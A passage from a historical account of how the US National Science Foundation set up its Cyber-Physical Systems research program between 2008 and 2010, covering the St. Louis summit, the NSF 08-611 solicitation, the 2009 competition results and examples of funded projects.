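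The plan that PCAST asked for was therefore almost certainly not finished by 2011, and there is no sign of it afterwards. However, PCAST (2013) found "notable progress" in multi-agency investment in computing that interacts with the physical world, and credited it to a response to its 2010 review. PCAST's other suggestion in 2007 was that agencies create programs across disciplines. NSF could do this alone, without a federal plan, and cited the 2007 report when it did so in NSF 08-611.

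## From the 2008 summit to the first solicitation and awards

After the PCAST report, NSF kept CPS inside the Computer Systems Research (CSR) program for fiscal 2008 instead of immediately creating a separate program. It gave CPS a more permanent place within CSR and let applicants request much more money.

### One more year inside CSR

CPS was the only one of the three themes NSF had tried in 2007 that kept its own heading in the next CSR solicitation, NSF 08-538. NSF wrote that it was enlarging the theme and "preparing for possible future expansion". CPS became half of a core area called Embedded, Hybrid, and Critical Systems, which Gill ran. The other half continued the older research on embedded systems.

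A team could now ask for up to $2 million over four years, five times the 2007 maximum. CSR had $37 million for 50 to 60 awards, and NSF again set no separate amount for CPS.

NSF split the theme in two. CPS-T, for "technology base", continued the previous year's call for new system software. CPS-E was for exploratory work on computing in engineering, materials, transportation, energy, biology and medicine. The engineering directorate (ENG) would help review the CPS-E proposals, so an engineer proposing a new kind of vehicle would have reviewers who knew the subject. ENG agreed only to consider paying part of the cost.

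NSF began planning a fiscal 2009 program before it could learn from CPS-E whether the two directorates could agree on what to fund. CPS-E proposals were due on April 23, 2008, and Wing's slides from the next day list the fiscal 2009 program as "under construction", with ENG and every division of the computing directorate (CISE) taking part.

### The St. Louis summit

Wing showed those slides to researchers at the CPS Summit, which NSF sponsored in St. Louis on April 24 and 25. She asked them for a research agenda and a plan for carrying it out. She also asked for advice on which other directorates and agencies should join and how large the awards should be, from funding for a single researcher to funding for a center. Wing told them that NSF could use their report "to shape a new broad-based initiative", whereas workshop reports usually argue that a subject deserves research.

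According to the agenda in CPS-VO's *CPS Summit*, participants spent the next morning on problems within their existing fields and the afternoon on problems that crossed them. One afternoon group had to work out which disciplines a CPS program should include and what kind, size and length of project would work best. Likely applicants were therefore advising NSF on grants they would soon seek. All 14 members of the organizing committee came from universities. One was Wei Zhao, who had sponsored the Austin workshop as an NSF division director and had since moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

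It is hard to tell how much difference the summit made. A steering group had finished an executive summary on March 6, seven weeks before it, and Wing asked participants to read it. *Cyber-Physical Systems Initiative* (Branicky, Gill and Midkiff, 2008) took its examples of what CPS research might achieve from that summary, including more efficient aircraft, better prosthetics and highways that can safely carry denser traffic. The solicitation that followed settles most of the questions NSF put to the afternoon group, but NSF was already drafting a program when it asked them.

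Wing also gave the summit a model of how research in one industry could help the others, drawn like a flower with fundamental research at the center and industries as the petals. In *Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wing (2009) explained that a researcher starts with a problem from one industry, generalizes the problem or its solution, and applies the general version elsewhere. For example, a researcher might start with the carmaker whose suppliers' programs compete for one processor, and prove a way to reserve time for any set of programs with deadlines. An aircraft maker could then use the same proof.

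This works only for the part of each problem that industries share, which Gill roughly estimated at 60% that November. Wing's petals included finance, which has no obvious physical side. NSF did not name finance among the sectors in the solicitation, and by 2010 Gill's version of the flower had agriculture in its place.

### What NSF asked for in NSF 08-611

At the summit, Wing expected the new solicitation to come out in the summer of 2008. It has a fiscal 2008 number, so NSF probably issued it by the end of September, when that fiscal year ended. It was certainly public by November 6, when a web archive at the University of North Texas copied NSF's page. Applicants had at least 16 weeks before the February 27, 2009, deadline.

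The National Science Foundation described NSF 08-611 as a joint program of CISE and ENG. Gill was the contact for CISE and Scott Midkiff for ENG. Five more program directors assisted them, three from CISE and two from ENG.

NSF gave four reasons why progress had stalled:

- Systems took far longer to develop as they grew more complex, and certification had come to account for more than half of their total cost.
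- Computer scientists and engineers used mathematical tools that did not fit together, so designers had to commit themselves early and cautiously.
- Companies were afraid to make even small software changes to working systems, because they could not predict the side effects.
- Existing systems coped badly with uncertainty.

NSF gave no source for the certification figure, which looks too high for at least one industry. That July, Winter had told Congress that *all* CPS work made up nearly half the cost of developing an airliner.

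The second reason matters most for the program. Like Edward Lee, Wing complained in the article that programming abstractions ignore time. Wing also criticized engineers for leaving wide safety margins to keep a fault in one part from spreading, and for treating network delays and scheduling as details for later. As a result, teams separate the software from the machine before anyone can compare the alternatives.

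NSF argued that without a theory that covered both, nobody could guarantee safety by design, and developers had to rely on testing, which was becoming intractable. For example, a system with 30 independent on-off conditions has 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Trying them all at one test a second would take 34 years, and each further condition would double that. Those tests would still not cover differences in timing.

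NSF invited research under three themes:

- Foundations: theories and models that treat the discrete and the continuous together.
- Methods and Tools: programming languages, design tools and ways of proving that a combined system behaves correctly.
- Components, Run-time Substrates, and Systems: new hardware, operating systems and complete machines, for uses such as networks of implanted medical devices or teams of rescue robots.

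Safety and certification recur throughout the solicitation. NSF wanted hardware and software to be "certifiable at all levels", and it wanted new ways to specify and verify systems that regulators would have to approve. It also wanted more autonomy, including algorithms for groups of mobile machines that could work safely in unpredictable surroundings. Some systems were to adapt to change and improve their performance over time, though the term "machine learning" does not appear in the solicitation. Adaptation conflicts with certification because a regulator approves a system as it behaves when tested, and an adaptive system may behave differently later. NSF left that problem to the applicants. It did not make safety a separate criterion for reviewers, who had to consider how well a proposal integrated the cyber and physical sides and whether it addressed the themes.

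NSF also offered one group up to $200,000 a year for five years to run a CPS "virtual organization". The group would share research results and tools, hold workshops and collect problems from industry. Companies that took part had to cover their own costs. NSF required every funded project to send people to an annual meeting.

### How far $30 million would go

NSF planned to make 30 to 40 awards with about $30 million. Small projects could receive up to $600,000 over three years, Medium projects up to $1.5 million over three years, and Large projects up to $5 million over five.

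If the $30 million had to cover the whole life of every award, three Large projects at the ceiling would take $15 million. The other 27 to 37 awards would share the remaining $15 million, an average of about $400,000 to $560,000 each. NSF expected most Small projects to cost no more than $450,000. At that price, 27 awards could include only two Medium projects at the ceiling, and the other 25 would have to be Small.

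So either NSF expected to fund mostly Small projects, or the $30 million was not meant to cover every award in full. NSF could make "continuing grants", which it pays in installments. If the $30 million covered only the first installments of some awards, NSF could support much more work, but it would commit money from later years' budgets.

### Applicants with existing work

A new program with more money was bound to attract researchers who would retitle old projects. Wing had raised this concern at the summit, asking people to consider what their field could add instead of thinking "Here's an opportunity for my community."

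NSF still needed the existing fields, because a new one had no researchers of its own. At a workshop on transportation in November 2008, Branicky and colleagues advised people from any field "X" to "Expand X, Rethink X". They asked whether X's methods for planning or scheduling could be generalized, and whether its work on one hard application could help with others.

On December 15, NSF held an information day in Arlington and webcast it. According to the agenda in CPS-VO's *CPS Information Day*, senior officials from both directorates opened the meeting. Gill then covered the CPS program's background and Baheti its structure, and a panel of program directors took questions. At the end of the day, researchers could meet one-on-one with a program director for ten minutes.

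NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Solicitation Frequently Asked Questions*, which followed the meeting, contains the firmest rules. The CPS program would not fund proposals that dealt only with a traditional topic covered by an existing program, or that were purely about software or purely about physical systems. NSF used robotics as an example. A study of kinematics, the geometry of how a robot moves, might suit one of the older programs, but a CPS project on robots should produce ideas that also worked in another sector, such as transportation or the power grid.

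NSF did not require teams to include a computer scientist, and it promised reviewers from both computing and engineering. It also allowed applicants in one size category to review proposals in another. This was probably hard to avoid in such a small field, but it meant that some of the people judging what counted as CPS had their own proposals in the competition.

These rules are weak because NSF used the word "exclusively" each time. An applicant could technically comply by adding a physical example to a software proposal, and reviewers then had to decide whether the two parts really depended on each other.

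### The 2009 competition

NSF received 642 proposals asking for $580 million, according to Gill's *CPS: The First Year* (2010), a talk at a conference that April. They made up 527 projects, presumably because universities working together could each submit a proposal. One of the 527 appears to be the virtual organization, which went to Vanderbilt University. The others break down as follows:

| | Most a project could receive | Projects proposed | Projects funded | Success rate |
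|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $600,000 | 248 | 30 | 12% |
| Medium | $1.5 million | 249 | 26 | 10% |
| Large | $5 million | 29 | 2 | 7% |

Gill's slide on the response, headed "642 Proposals !?!", lists several explanations, including the PCAST report, demand built up by the workshops and earlier grants, and a great deal of publicity by Wing and others. The last is the economic stimulus, which "pushed over the edge". President Obama signed the stimulus act on February 17, 2009, ten days before the deadline, so it may have encouraged some late applicants but cannot explain most of the interest.

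NSF awarded $45 million in the first competition, of which $15.8 million was stimulus money. The remaining $29.2 million was almost exactly what NSF had planned to spend. Without the stimulus, the competition would have been about a third smaller.

The number and mix of awards differed more from the plan. NSF funded 58 research projects instead of 30 to 40, and nearly half were Medium. The $45 million total is about two-thirds of the $67 million that the projects would have cost if each had received the maximum for its category. Applicants as a whole had asked for 87% of the maximum for their categories, so NSF must have cut budgets, chosen cheaper projects, or left later installments out of the $45 million. Gill's slides do not show which. If later installments were left out, the average of about $0.78 million per project is too low.

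Running the competition took more people than the seven program directors named in the solicitation. Gill thanked 17 others by name, 12 of them from CISE and four from ENG. The program was formally joint and jointly funded, but after a year Gill, one of its founders, still listed "expanding involvement of engineering, physical disciplines" among the tasks ahead.

### What the money paid for

Gill grouped the awards under health and medicine, energy and the environment, transportation, "new system science" and platforms. Ten of the 32 projects Gill gave as examples were in health and medicine, more than in any other group.

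One of these was a Small project at the University of Washington, under Blake Hannaford, on robots that let a surgeon operate from a distance. According to abstracts on CPS-VO, the team already had a surgical robot that other researchers could use, and wanted to add better networking, some robotic intelligence and new controllers. Other groups, including one at Johns Hopkins, could then connect to it remotely and test their ideas in realistic conditions, including operations on animals. Network delay affects the surgery itself. If a tool moves at 20 millimetres a second and the picture reaches the surgeon a quarter of a second late, the tool is already 5 millimetres beyond where the surgeon sees it.

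Insup Lee's group at the University of Pennsylvania worked with Kansas State University on software to coordinate medical devices from different makers. This was the operating-room problem from the medical workshop Lee had chaired in 2005. The team planned to give regulators evidence from formal models of the devices, and to build in a "black box" recorder so that investigators could find the cause of a failure.

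A project at the Universities of Michigan and Massachusetts came closest to the theory that NSF wanted. Kang Shin, Mani Krishna and their colleagues set out to measure how much worse a machine performs as its computer responds more slowly, and to allocate processor time accordingly. In a car at 30 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 3 metres to the stopping distance. At 10 metres per second it adds only 1 metre, so in slow traffic the processor can run another task first. The researchers planned to demonstrate the method on unmanned aircraft.

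Applicants brought machine learning into the program. A team at Carnegie Mellon proposed using it to work out how much electricity each appliance in a building was using from a single meter for the whole building. Adrian Agogino at the University of California, Santa Cruz, led a project in which software agents would learn to reduce air traffic congestion. Because an agent that learns to cut delays on its own route may push them onto another, Agogino's team looked for rewards that an agent could maximize only by improving traffic as a whole.

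The abstracts are mixed evidence on whether NSF kept out old work. The Michigan and Massachusetts team wrote that the project rested on "a large body of our prior work", but its subject was the link between computing and control. A project at the University of Utah and the University of South Florida is a less clear case. It proposed to extend tools for checking electronic circuits to cyber-physical systems, and its abstract mentions no particular physical system. NSF had said that CPS research would build on existing tools, so this may be the kind of rethinking it wanted, though a skeptic could call it circuit verification under a broader name.

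Some of the money also went to people who had helped make the case for the program. At least three of the summit's 14 organizers, Insup Lee, Shin and Jack Stankovic, shared in awards. They were prominent researchers in the field and would have been strong applicants anyway, but they were not disinterested advisers.

### The second call

NSF made only small changes in its fiscal 2010 solicitation, NSF 10-515. It stopped inviting proposals for the virtual organization, since Vanderbilt now had the award, and Baheti replaced Midkiff as the contact for ENG. NSF also moved part of the FAQ into the solicitation. Anyone proposing new components or systems now had to explain how the cyber and physical sides interacted and what the work would add to CPS in general, and NSF repeated that proposals on topics belonging to an existing program should go to that program. In the first solicitation, NSF had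 expected to spend $20 million to $30 million on each later competition. It now planned to spend about $30 million every year, without stimulus money. As of July 2026, the latest version NSF listed was the fiscal 2025 solicitation, NSF 25-543.
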